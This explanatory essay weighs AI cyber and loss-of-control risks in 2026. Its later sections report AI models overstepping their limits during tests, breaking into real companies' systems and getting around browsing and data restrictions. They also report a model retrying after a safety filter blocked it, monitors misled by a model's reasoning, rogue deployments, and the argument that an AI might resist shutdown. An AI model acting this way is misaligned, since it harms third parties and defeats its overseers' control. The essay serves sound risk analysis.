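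In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) argues that fear of extinction mainly distracts people from surveillance and the power of a few large companies. He also thinks it helps those companies present themselves as the only credible managers of the risk. That could be true whether or not the risk is real.

El Louadi's main evidence is that nobody had observed an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines, in the sixty years since the mathematician I. J. Good described one. He concluded that people should become more skeptical. But for most of that time no computer could write a useful program of any length, let alone design a better computer, so the lack of an explosion in those years is very weak evidence against a future one. He also listed misalignment in superintelligent systems as a risk with no observed cases. Less than eight months later, OpenAI's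 agents attacked Hugging Face. They were not superintelligent, so his claim was still true if read strictly, but the attack made it much less reassuring.

### The warnings before September 11, 2001

Defenders of AI warnings draw an analogy with the September 11 attacks. The commission that investigated the attacks blamed a "failure of imagination", and several former officials now see the same failure over AI. Lawson (2026) collects their statements in *The 9/11 Lesson for AI?*. Ben Buchanan, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, told the House Intelligence Committee that AI is advancing faster than institutions are adapting, and that private companies now hold the most important information. Jen Easterly, a former head of the American cybersecurity agency CISA, wrote that signs of danger are often visible but nobody assembles them into a picture that prompts action. Philip Bobbitt, a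 White House official under President Clinton, warned of an AI-designed cyberattack on critical infrastructure and an AI-designed pathogen.

Lawson thinks the opposite lesson is right. Officials in the late 1990s imagined so many exotic attacks, especially cyberattacks and biological weapons, that they didn't know which to concentrate on, but the hijackers in 2001 used knives and passenger planes. Lawson worked on a database of chemical and biological terrorism in 1999, when the main example was Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that killed people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995 but failed in its attempts to use anthrax.

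Both sides are partly right. The government did receive good warnings about al-Qaida, including a CIA briefing for President Bush in August 2001 titled "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US". Al-Qaida had bombed two American embassies in 1998 and a warship in 2000. Those warnings named an attacker with a declared aim and a record of killing Americans, while warnings of cyberterrorism usually identified no attacker with either. But Lawson somewhat overstates how imaginary the exotic threats were. Within weeks of September 11, someone mailed anthrax to journalists and senators, killing five people.

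The CIA's briefing was right, though it would also do badly on the tests in the table because it gave no date, probability or precise target. So a warning that can't be scored may still deserve action, and before the event it is better judged by the evidence for it. In 2001 that evidence was a series of smaller attacks by the same group. The nearest equivalents for AI are documented cases of people using it in attacks and of agents acting against instructions, which deserve more weight than any number of exercises. But comparing AI warnings to September 11 is as selective as comparing them to a famous false alarm.

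### Forecasters who kept score

The best test of AI forecasts so far comes from people who gave numerical probabilities on questions with deadlines. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a tournament the institute held with 169 people between June and October 2022. Some were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and the others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. The organizers rewarded both groups for accuracy and for persuading other participants.

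Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* recounts how experts and superforecasters failed to converge, despite hopes that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead them to similar answers. The median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. Experts may worry more because they know more, or because worried people are more likely to enter the field. Superforecasters have good records, but those records cover questions that resolve in months or a few years.

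Hubinger's figure is far above both. If the risk were constant, 3 percent by 2100 would mean about 0.04 percent a year, and more than 10 percent in a decade would mean at least 1 percent a year, roughly 27 times as much. Hardly anyone expects the risk to be constant, however. The tournament also ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so some of the experts would probably give higher figures today. Still, his estimate shouldn't be taken as the typical expert view.

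By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions had answers, and the two groups had been about equally accurate overall. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that both groups had underestimated AI progress, and that the superforecasters had done worse. On three standard tests of AI models, covering mathematics, general knowledge and the understanding of long texts, experts had given the scores that models reached a 21 to 44 percent chance, and superforecasters 7 to 20 percent. In July 2025 AI systems also reached the gold medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Experts had given this an 8.6 percent chance and superforecasters 2.3 percent, which earned them very poor Brier scores of 0.84 and 0.95 respectively.

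This is the opposite of what happened with the cyber warnings, where events were milder than the alarmed majority in Pew's survey expected. The AI results are a good reason to distrust anyone who dismisses AI risk because they expect slow progress, and probably a reason to raise the superforecasters' estimates somewhat. But all four results may reflect a single mistake about how fast AI would improve, which would make them weaker evidence than four independent errors. They also measure ability rather than harm, and a person can underestimate how soon an AI will solve olympiad problems and still be right that it won't kill anyone.

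Waiting won't settle the disagreement about extinction either. If humanity survives to 2100, that outcome will have been only about 1.03 times as likely under the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent as under the experts' 3 percent. Questions about smaller harms would distinguish the two groups' forecasts much sooner. One such question is whether an AI agent acting against its operators' instructions will cause $1 billion of damage by the end of 2028.

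## Whether AI makes the old cyber warning more likely to come true

AI has made it easier to break into computers and has probably made a cyber Pearl Harbor somewhat more likely, though it is hard to tell how much. The incidents of 2026 mostly show intruders needing less skill and time. But there were other reasons no large attack came: few attackers wanted one, machinery is hard to damage over a network, and victims made repairs quickly. Only attacks that people direct count here, since the old warning assumed a hostile attacker.

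About fifty experts from government, industry and universities who met in Washington in July 2025 broadly agreed that attackers' use of AI had been incremental, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026). Criminals kept to fake emails, stolen passwords and known flaws because these still paid, and one participant remarked that bad actors make plenty of money without AI. If so, attackers made little use of AI mainly because they didn't need it, and the lack of change in 2025 was poor evidence of what it could do for them.

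### Skill and the Korean banks

The best public case of AI doing a hacker's work is a series of break-ins at South Korean banks that came to light on 30 September 2026. *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) reports that they exposed the personal data of at least 68,000 people at seven or more financial firms, and calls them the first known case of AI agents hacking the financial sector. Shinhan Bank accounted for about 25,000 of the victims, and the data taken from it included names, phone numbers, incomes and loan limits. Two other large banks, KB Kookmin and Hana, reported only 119 and 89 victims (Lee, 2026, *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis*).

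The attacker used ARTEX, a Chinese tool that tests an organization's defenses by attacking them. It can automatically scan for weaknesses and work out a route through them. Lee (2026) reports in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* that CrowdStrike found the attacker had combined ARTEX with two Chinese AI models and one American one, which ran inside Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code.

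This case doesn't establish President Lee Jae Myung's claim that people can now use AI to hack "with ease even without specialized skills", though the claim may be true. CrowdStrike pointed to a possible Chinese-speaking attacker who wanted money, and a week after the news broke, the police still didn't know whether they were looking for one person or a group. An expert who used ARTEX to save time could have left much the same traces as a beginner who couldn't have managed without it. If AI mainly saves experts time, existing attackers will attack more often, but if it replaces expertise, there will also be new attackers, some of whom may have different aims.

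The break-ins may have frightened customers more than they harmed them. Demand deposits at the five largest banks fell about 3 percent, from 675.5 trillion won on 30 September to 655.4 trillion on 11 October, according to Park (2026), in *Banks race to ramp up AI defenses as deposits fall after cyberattacks*. Some of that could be the ordinary movement of money after the end of a quarter, and the drop is far smaller than a bank run would cause.

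Unreliable AI agents are also much more useful for stealing data than for a cyber Pearl Harbor. Participants at the Washington meeting in 2025 discussed research showing that the best agents succeeded half the time at software tasks lasting about an hour. A thief with that success rate can try a hundred banks and expect to get into fifty. But suppose an attacker needs to disable ten power sites at the same moment, with one try at each. With a 50 percent chance at each site, the whole attack would work about one time in a thousand, but with a 95 percent chance it would work about 60 percent of the time. The protection that unreliability provides therefore shrinks quickly as agents improve, and they have improved a great deal since 2025.

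### Mythos and the time between patch and attack

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of a leap in its hacking ability. Its Project Glasswing program gave selected organizations access so that they could secure their software. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

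The Korean attacker didn't need Mythos. If the trend had continued without Mythos, other models would have reached the same level around November, so the restriction could give defenders only a few extra months. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

AI that is better at exploiting flaws than at finding them is still very useful to attackers, because a published patch shows where the flaw was. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of the software and write an exploit that works on anyone who hasn't updated. According to *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), Google reported in November that hackers were using language models to do this. WannaCry infected many computers in 2017, two months after Microsoft released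 a patch. Bridgewater calculates that attackers now first use a flaw 11 days after its disclosure, on average. Taking two months to update was already careless in 2017, and at today's average it would leave an organization open to attack for most of that time.

AI has also made attacks easier to carry out. ARTEX is open-source, so anyone can obtain it, and the FBI warned in November that hackers had used it to automate several stages of their attacks at "machine speed", according to The Washington Post's *What we know about why everything seems to be breaking at once* (2026).

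### The PHP flaws

The biggest scare of the year concerned PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70 percent of websites use. On 21 October 2026 its developers released emergency patches for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found the flaws during audits with OpenAI's and Google's models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). News of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to write exploits before website owners could install the patches. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, as TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) recounts.

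The feared wave of attacks did not come in the first days. By 26 October attackers had succeeded against decoy servers that a researcher had left open, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reported no mass exploitation. In mid-November Grantham-Philips and colleagues described limited outages and delays from patching PHP, but no large attack through the flaws. Any spying through the flaws might not have been detected yet.

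This was a success for the defenders, since researchers found the flaws first and most of the harm was inconvenience. It also shows another way an attacker could cause a disaster that hasn't happened yet, a wiper attack as widespread as the CrowdStrike outage. If a single flaw gave access to most of the world's websites, an attacker could wipe them without taking over a software company's update system. The result would be extremely expensive, but web servers don't usually control turbines, and owners with good backups could restore their sites.

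### What failed in November

Three weeks later a run of outages convinced many Americans that an attack had begun. The organizations affected gave much duller explanations.

| Organization | Date | Explanation | Did hurried patching cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 12–13 November | A defect in a fix from July | Unlikely: the fix was more than three months old |
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | 13 November | A contractor's upgrade of old wiring | No sign of it |
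| United Airlines | 16 November | A technical issue | Not explained |
| JPMorgan Chase | 16 November | A software bug | Not explained |
| Apple | 17 November | An internal update | Not explained |
| Marriott | 17 November | A technical issue | Not explained |
| NSA | 17 November | Scheduled routine maintenance | Yes, according to the director of national intelligence |

The popular explanation is that organizations broke their own systems while rushing to fix flaws that AI had found. Adam Segal, who directs the digital policy program at the Council on Foreign Relations, gave a version of it in the Council's *Are Tech Outages a Warning of an AI Pearl Harbor?* (2026). He placed Microsoft's outage in this category and thought the FAA's had come from "some type of update as well". But the NSA's outage is the only one that an official has publicly tied to the rush. Jay Clayton, the director of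 national intelligence, said that some systems, including the NSA's, had not restarted properly after the PHP patches. Vasant Dhar, a professor of data science at New York University, complained that "no one has fully explained anything", according to ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026). His complaint is too harsh on Microsoft and the FAA but fair for most of the others.

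Microsoft's account is the most detailed. In July it installed a Windows fix on the gateway servers through which customers reach its email service. Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) explains that Microsoft had tested the fix on less powerful machines, so it missed a defect that made servers with many processor cores freeze under heavy load. On 12 November some servers were already out of use, and traffic from Microsoft's Teams program had moved onto the same gateways. Servers began to freeze when American offices reached their busiest hours. The system automatically sent their traffic to healthy servers, which then froze too, and more than 80 percent had stopped within two hours. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) concludes that, without the defect, these conditions would normally have been harmless.

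The FAA halted departures across the country for more than four hours on 13 November, the longest nationwide stop in 25 years. Berger and Rose (2026) report in *FAA blames Friday's ground stop on 'equipment issue' during telecoms network upgrade* that the FAA's contractor L3Harris was updating old equipment. Officials said that replacing copper wire with fiber-optic cable at a site in Arkansas had sent more data through the network than an older system could handle. Airlines cancelled more than 18,000 flights in three days.

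Clayton told Congress that the outages were separate and caused by maintenance and technical changes, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio said they had nothing to do with criminals or another country. Markwayne Mullin, the secretary of homeland security, weakened the official account when he told Fox News that the events were unrelated but added that an unnamed technical expert blamed AI. Still, Microsoft and the FAA gave explanations specific enough that investigators could easily catch a lie, and no evidence of an attack has appeared since.

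### What the hackers of American agencies wanted

The intruders who broke into American government agencies that autumn seem mostly to have wanted information. In September the criminal group ShinyHunters claimed to have stolen FBI staff data that showed which analysts worked on China, Russia and electronic surveillance, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Stolen FBI data reveals employees’ roles in intelligence and surveillance*. In October activists who call themselves the Department of Peace said they had leaked records about Department of Homeland Security employees, which they described as a response to Mullin's promise of stricter immigration enforcement.

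In November someone broke into an unclassified system used by the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. One person familiar with the breach said the disruption was over, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked*. Hours later the Treasury reported an attack, though officials saw no sign of a wider campaign, according to Ancell (2026), in *US Treasury hit with cyberattack hours after CIA breach*. Federal News Network's *Treasury FinCEN systems latest to be hit by cyber incident* (2026) reports that the affected systems belonged to the Treasury's financial crimes unit. Nobody has publicly explained what those intruders were after. Segal said some of the breaches looked like data theft or espionage and none so far seemed aimed at disruption. He added that Iranian hackers, who would be more interested in disruption, might be behind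 some of them.

These breaches are weak evidence about AI, since hackers stole government files long before AI could help them, but they are better evidence about motive. When intruders reached important American systems, they generally did what spies, thieves and protesters had done before. North Korean hackers did the same on a larger scale in October, when they stole more than $6 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. That is more than half the usual estimate of the damage from NotPetya, and the thieves had strong reason to want the financial system to keep working.

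AI doesn't change what a government would gain from blacking out another country. It might make attackers harder to identify, as participants at the 2025 meeting worried, and so weaken the fear of retaliation. In Korea, however, CrowdStrike had a lead on the attacker's language and motive within about a week. An attack that paralyzed the United States would attract far more investigators than a theft of loan records, and the victim might not wait for certainty before retaliating.

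Small groups differ because some of them may not care about payment or survival. Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon official, told Axios that someone could already, in theory, ask an AI model to identify vulnerable hospitals and then try to take them offline. Ransomware attacks on hospitals have probably killed dozens of patients, though no one intended it. An attacker who wanted no ransom and used AI to shut down many hospitals at once could kill far more people, without needing to know how turbines or other industrial equipment work.

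### Machinery and repairs

AI has so far done much less for people who want to break physical equipment. In October officials suspected Iran of a series of cyberattacks on freezers at American military bases, Nextgov reported. If they were right, the attacks had physical effects, but the damage was to food.

The clearest AI advance of the year was in writing exploits, but the power grid attackers hardly needed exploits because stolen or default passwords often let them in. Their harder problem was learning how each site worked. AI could help with this, since a model with access to the equipment's manuals might have caught the Kyiv hackers' mistake with network addresses. But as Slayton pointed out, engineers never write down some of what they know, so a model can't read it. An attacker also needs equipment to test a plan on, such as a spare transformer, which a model can't supply.

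These limits will probably weaken before they disappear. An AI agent inside a plant's network could learn things that are in no manual by recording how the machinery behaves. It could do this at fifty plants at once, which would remove much of the protection that comes from every site being different. Nobody has publicly documented such an attack.

Quick repairs also limited the damage in 2026, though mainly from accidents. Microsoft restored email in about a day, and customers' messages were safe. Its usual rollback tools didn't work because the faulty fix was months old, and waiting traffic swamped each server as it restarted. Engineers eventually put back the earlier code and restarted the servers in batches. An attacker would have tried to destroy that earlier code. Fourteen years after his speech on the *Intrepid*, Leon Panetta told Axios he worried that AI would help adversaries cut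 the power and possibly disable the backup systems too. His fear is reasonable, since the Kyiv attackers attempted something like this in 2016, though they failed. The 2026 repairs don't show how well anyone would cope with such an attack.

### What defenders gained

Defenders have the same tools and, at the moment, often use them first. The cybersecurity world called October "Black October" because researchers disclosed so many serious flaws, many of them found by AI. In the cases that became public, the researchers mostly told the software's makers first. In November the startup Calif used AI to find a severe flaw in Java, a programming language that most of the largest American companies use, and Oracle patched it.

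AI can also prove that certain flaws are absent. In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude had written machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries (collections of code that other programs reuse), in some cases after patching bugs it had found. Unlike a test, which checks only the inputs someone tried, a proof covers every input within its stated limits. For example, Claude proved that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. That kind of error caused the CrowdStrike outage. Such proofs used to take a great deal of labor. The one for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

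A proof covers only the property that someone chose to state. None of these proofs would stop an employee from opening a malicious file or a wind farm operator from leaving a default password in place. Participants at the 2025 meeting expected AI to help defenders close software flaws faster than attackers could use them, and expected attackers to turn to deceiving people instead. If they were right, AI may remove the kind of flaw that made WannaCry possible but leave attackers the methods that worked in Ukraine.

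The larger difficulty is that finding a flaw doesn't repair the computers that have it. Arun Sundararajan, a professor at New York University, told ABC News that finding flaws had become dramatically better but fixing them had not sped up equally. Justin Cappos, a computer security professor at the same university, thinks AI is worse at writing patches than at exploiting bugs. The proof project is slight evidence against his view, but even a perfect patch does nothing until someone installs it. A small water company may have nobody to do that, and attackers can learn what to look for from every disclosure.

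Using AI for defense can also mean giving up older protections. To let banks use AI against hackers, South Korean regulators were considering relaxing rules that keep parts of the banks' networks separate. That may be a good trade, but separation stops intruders from moving through a network, the way intruders in Poland moved from a wind farm to a heating plant.

### Easterly and Hayden

Jen Easterly, the former head of CISA, told Axios that AI "isn't creating entirely new cyber risk" but "scaling existing weaknesses" in insecure software and fragile systems. She also thought AI made attacks harder to spot. The evidence from 2026 fits her view well. The Korean attacker stole the kind of data that hackers have always stolen, and the worst flaws were ordinary programming mistakes that people had overlooked.

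Her view still leaves room for serious harm. If AI allowed an attack like NotPetya on a hundred large companies at once, the risk would not be new, but the victims would all be competing for the same repair engineers. Several of the former officials Axios interviewed thought a series of smaller attacks could be as dangerous as a single large one.

Michael Hayden made a much stronger claim, that an unprecedented attack is "assured." If he meant a cyber Pearl Harbor, and "assured" means at least a 95 percent chance within five years, his claim implies a rate of about 0.6 attacks a year. That is seven times the highest rate consistent with the record since 1991 and more than 50 times the best estimate from that record. AI would have to account for the whole difference, and nothing that happened in 2026 suggests that it has so large an effect on attacks that destroy things and kill people.

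Hayden may have meant only an attack larger than any so far, which is much more likely. If conditions stayed the same, the largest attack of the past 35 years and the next five would be equally likely to fall in any of those 40 years, so the chance of a new record in the next five would be one in eight. If AI makes attacks four times as frequent, that chance rises to about 36 percent, or more if AI also makes them more severe. So Hayden could well be right about a record, but "assured" is too strong even for that. Easterly describes what has happened better than he does, though her view doesn't rule out the attack he expects.

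### Which brakes have weakened

| Brake | Condition in December 2026 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce skill | Weaker for break-ins, perhaps much weaker | ARTEX at the Korean banks |
| Slow preparation | Weaker where a published flaw gives access | An average of 11 days from disclosure to first use |
| Cost | Lower for theft, unclear for sabotage | Free tools that automate several stages of an attack |
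| Restraint | Little change from AI | Spies, thieves and protesters still behave much as they did |
| Difficulty of physical effects | Mostly holding | No known blackout or destroyed plant that depended on AI |
| Quick recovery | Held against accidents, untested against AI | Microsoft restored email in about a day |

How much the weaker restraints matter depends mostly on who gains the new skill. Suppose that five governments could already carry out a cyber Pearl Harbor, and that together they account for the best estimate of 1.1 percent a year. If AI makes another 45 groups equally capable and equally willing, the rate rises to 11 percent a year. If the new groups are mostly criminals who want money and are only a tenth as willing, it rises to about 2 percent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why estimating the risk requires more than counting capable attackers. A few groups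 that wanted mass death for its own sake could add more risk than dozens of groups that wanted money.

No publicly known event of 2026 meets the original definition of a cyber Pearl Harbor. The FAA's failure came closest in scale, since it stopped departures nationwide without warning, but it was not an attack and damaged nothing beyond the network itself. Attackers took data in the Korean thefts and the breaches of American agencies. The July attacks on water systems were probably the nearest to what Panetta described, but they did not poison a city.

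## How losing control of an AI system differs from a cyberattack

Losing control of an AI system doesn't require a hostile attacker, so it can't be prevented by the motives that restrain attackers, such as a government's fear of retaliation or a criminal's wish for a ransom. But a system that nobody has told to destroy anything has no obvious reason to do so. Anyone who predicts a catastrophe from loss of control therefore has to explain why the system would cause one.

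### The argument in four steps

The usual argument depends on four claims:

1. Developers build agents that plan and act as well as people do, or better.
2. The agents' goals diverge from what their operators intended.
3. The agents have the means to act on those goals in the world.
4. People fail to stop or correct them.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) explains the reasoning behind these claims. Goals diverge partly because it is hard to specify exactly what one wants. King Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and then found that he couldn't eat. A system may also adopt goals that nobody gave it, such as gaining money and computing power or staying in operation, because these help with almost any task. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. Even a system that doesn't value its own survival could resist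 a shutdown, because it can't finish its task once someone turns it off.

After an intelligence explosion like the one I. J. Good described, an AI system could be far more capable than any person. If its operators then noticed that its goals were wrong, they would be trying to correct a system that could plan better than they could.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people could lose control of an AI system without the system being hostile, and that not every capable system will necessarily seek power. They also distinguish loss of control from catastrophe. For catastrophe to follow, the harm would still have to spread, continue despite every attempt to interrupt it and leave people unable to recover, and evidence for one of these stages is not evidence for the others.

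The probability one assigns to the conclusion of a long argument like this depends heavily on one's confidence in each step. Someone who gives each of the four claims a 90 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should put the chance of losing control at 66 percent, but at 50 percent per claim that chance falls to 6 percent.

Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, take the danger seriously but complain that most accounts of it are vague. They say writers on AI safety show that a catastrophe is conceivable without explaining how a misaligned system would turn its goals into large-scale damage. This is fair of much of the older literature, which philosophers wrote before AI agents could do much. There have been real cases to examine since the summer of 2026.

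### Models that entered real systems

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during hacking tests. In each test the model had to find a piece of information hidden on a fictional target's computers. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left the connection open.

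Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository. In the hour or so the package was available, 15 real systems installed it. The model then used what it obtained from one of them to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of live data. An unreleased research model broke into a third organization's application. The fourth case, from January, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

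Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) blamed the setup more than the models, because the models' written reasoning described the internet as a simulation. Six weeks later Anthropic revised this view, concluding that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 case with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model behaved much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

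Anthropic now attributes the cases to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and to recklessness in pursuit of a task. It found no attempt to hide evidence, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. The finding about concealment is slightly less reassuring because, in later questioning, Mythos 5 admitted possible harm more readily when researchers told it that no outside observer would see the answers. Anthropic was also judging its own product, though it has given METR wide access for an independent investigation.

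The incidents were small and are over. But Anthropic discovered them all afterward, by searching old records, and the first two victims it reached had not noticed them. The repository's own security system removed the malicious package. The research model stopped its attack once its reasoning identified the target as real. That was partly luck, because when Anthropic restarted the model from points in the same record, it usually continued the attack.

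Break-ins were also rare, occurring in six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic first reviewed, or about one in 23,500. A later search of roughly 481 million records found no other case as serious as these four. Anthropic thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling the model to attack anything and the usual safeguards are on.

Other developers have had similar cases. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped from an isolated test by exploiting a previously unknown flaw, which Anthropic's models never needed to do. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). A faulty setup can't explain every case, because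 Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a British government test in which Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access and still took unauthorized actions.

In October Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases on real websites, some run by American federal, state and local agencies. Claude ran commands on a server without permission, submitted a sensitive form, and got around restrictions on data and on its own browsing tool. Anthropic called the effects minimal and the behavior much less severe than the break-ins. But a model had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the police complained that detecting and reporting it had taken two months, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026).

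These cases are good evidence that agents will sometimes act against their operators' intentions and can do so on other people's computers. They are much weaker evidence that operators will be unable to stop such agents, because in Anthropic's cases nobody tried to stop an agent and failed. The cases also showed only agents misreading their instructions, which is a much smaller problem than agents having lasting goals of their own.

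The best public evidence about whether operators could stop an agent is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR asked whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they could plausibly start a small one but could not make it hard to shut down. METR expected this to change substantially within months. The companies could remove private information or withdraw without explanation, and METR admits it left out some unflattering claims, so the public account may be slightly too favorable to them.

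### Which restraints still work

| Question | Cyberattack | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides to do the damage? | A government, gang or individual | Perhaps nobody |
| What deters it? | Retaliation, arrest or the loss of a ransom | Nothing deters the system, though its operators may fear blame |
| Does it adapt? | A worm doesn't, and its makers need time to rewrite it | An agent can, though in simple ways so far |
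| Do copies fail together? | Computers with the same software often do | Agents built on the same model may |
| Can victims undo the damage? | Usually, in days or weeks | Probably, if they can also remove the system |
| Do small failures come first? | Yes, for decades, with no catastrophe so far | Yes in 2026, though developers noticed many of them late |

The motives that restrain governments and criminals don't apply to a system that nobody is directing. Its operators still have something to lose. Anthropic, for example, stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found signs of the first cases. Fear of blame can make operators more careful beforehand or quicker to respond, but it doesn't help if they can no longer control the system.

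The lack of a hostile motive also makes catastrophe less likely in one respect. An attacker who wants to hurt a country looks for the targets where an attack would do the most damage. An AI system pursuing a task does harm only when the harm helps with the task or when the system acts carelessly. The models in Anthropic's tests broke into databases because they were looking for hidden information. Very few tasks would require a system to cause a blackout.

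The argument for catastrophe therefore relies heavily on instrumental goals, and the 2026 cases offer only slight evidence of them. Mythos 5 tried to get money for a service it needed, which is a small example of seeking resources. But none of the models in the three cases disclosed in July copied itself elsewhere or deliberately tried to escape its test.

Machinery is equally hard to damage no matter who attacks it. An AI system would still need to know how a particular substation works before it could wreck it, and a crew could still close the breakers by hand. The system would also have a weakness that human attackers lack. It runs on chips in data centers that use a great deal of electricity, so blacking out a whole country might shut it down too.

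However, these protections weaken as AI becomes more capable, which is also when losing control of it would be most dangerous. A system that could outwit its operators could probably learn how a substation works. People who find the technical limits reassuring should therefore say how capable a system they are assuming.

An AI agent can also respond to countermeasures, which WannaCry and the other worms of 2017 could not do. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5 against a filter that blocks dangerous actions, the model often tried a similar action after the filter stopped it. But it made only simple changes, and Anthropic believes the filter would mostly have worked. This ability to adapt is far less than an agent would need to defeat everyone trying to stop it.

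Developers increasingly use AI to monitor other AI, and the same tests exposed a weakness in this approach. One monitor, which reviews records after the event, flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions in the repository case. It relied on the model's written reasoning, which described everything as simulated. When researchers showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about half. Newer monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behavior reliably, so this weakness seems fixable.

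#### Copies of the same model

Companies run many copies of one model, so a flaw in the model is in every copy. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing dangerously in any month. If the failures are independent, one agent fails per month on average, and the company can learn from each failure. If a shared flaw makes all the agents fail at the same moment, the monthly average is the same, but the company goes about 83 years on average without a failure and then has 1,000 at once, with almost no warning.

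The evidence on how similarly copies of a model behave is mixed. Four runs of Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company. In all four, the model eventually recognized in its reasoning that the company was real, and none stopped for that reason. The research model, by contrast, stopped in one run but continued in most reruns from the same record. Copies of a model seem to share its bad habits without always making the same choices. This makes it less likely that every copy would fail at once, but if a tenth of a million agents failed, that would still be 100,000 agents.

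#### Damage that nobody repairs

People could repair most of the damage an uncontrolled agent could do to computers, as they did after NotPetya, provided they could also remove the agent. A company that restores its servers while an agent is still inside may have to restore them again. Manual controls would still work, as they did in Ukraine.

Sienicki and Sienicki describe another possibility, with no equivalent in the cyber record. People might hand over more and more decisions to AI systems until they had no realistic way to take them back. There would be no sudden destruction, and people might be unable to say when they lost control. Handing over decisions doesn't by itself mean losing control, since people may keep the right and the ability to reverse them. But repair crews and backups would be little use against this kind of loss, and people searching for near misses would probably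 overlook it.

### How quickly control could be lost

Small failures are most useful as warnings if developers have time to fix the cause before the next, more capable system arrives. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggests that they now have less time. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. The earlier period ran from March 2024 to October 2025, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

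According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR's researchers spent 11 weeks on the assessment, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. They tentatively estimated that help from AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If that means 80 percent of the extra speed, then without that help Anthropic would be progressing only about 1.2 times as fast as before.

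The figure of two is uncertain. Depending on the analysis, the speed-up could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and progress on messier work could be slower. METR also says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it might help competitors. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgment on the central point, though METR has no obvious reason to favor either side.

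Suppose a new safeguard takes a year to develop and test. If the pace of AI progress has doubled, models will advance in that year as much as they used to in two. At the low end of METR's range, they will advance as much as they used to in about 13 months, and at the high end, in nearly three years. By the time the safeguard is ready, the system it was designed for may no longer be in use. AI may also speed up work on safeguards, which would partly offset this.

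A doubling is still far from the explosive self-improvement in the original argument. Suppose one large step in AI capability takes 12 months, and each step speeds up research enough to do the same amount of work in 80 percent of the time. If every step took the same amount of work, the steps would last 12 months, 9.6, 7.7 and so on, and an unlimited number would fit into five years. But if each step took 25 percent more work than the last, every one would last 12 months, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. A single measured speed-up can't show which case is closer to the truth.

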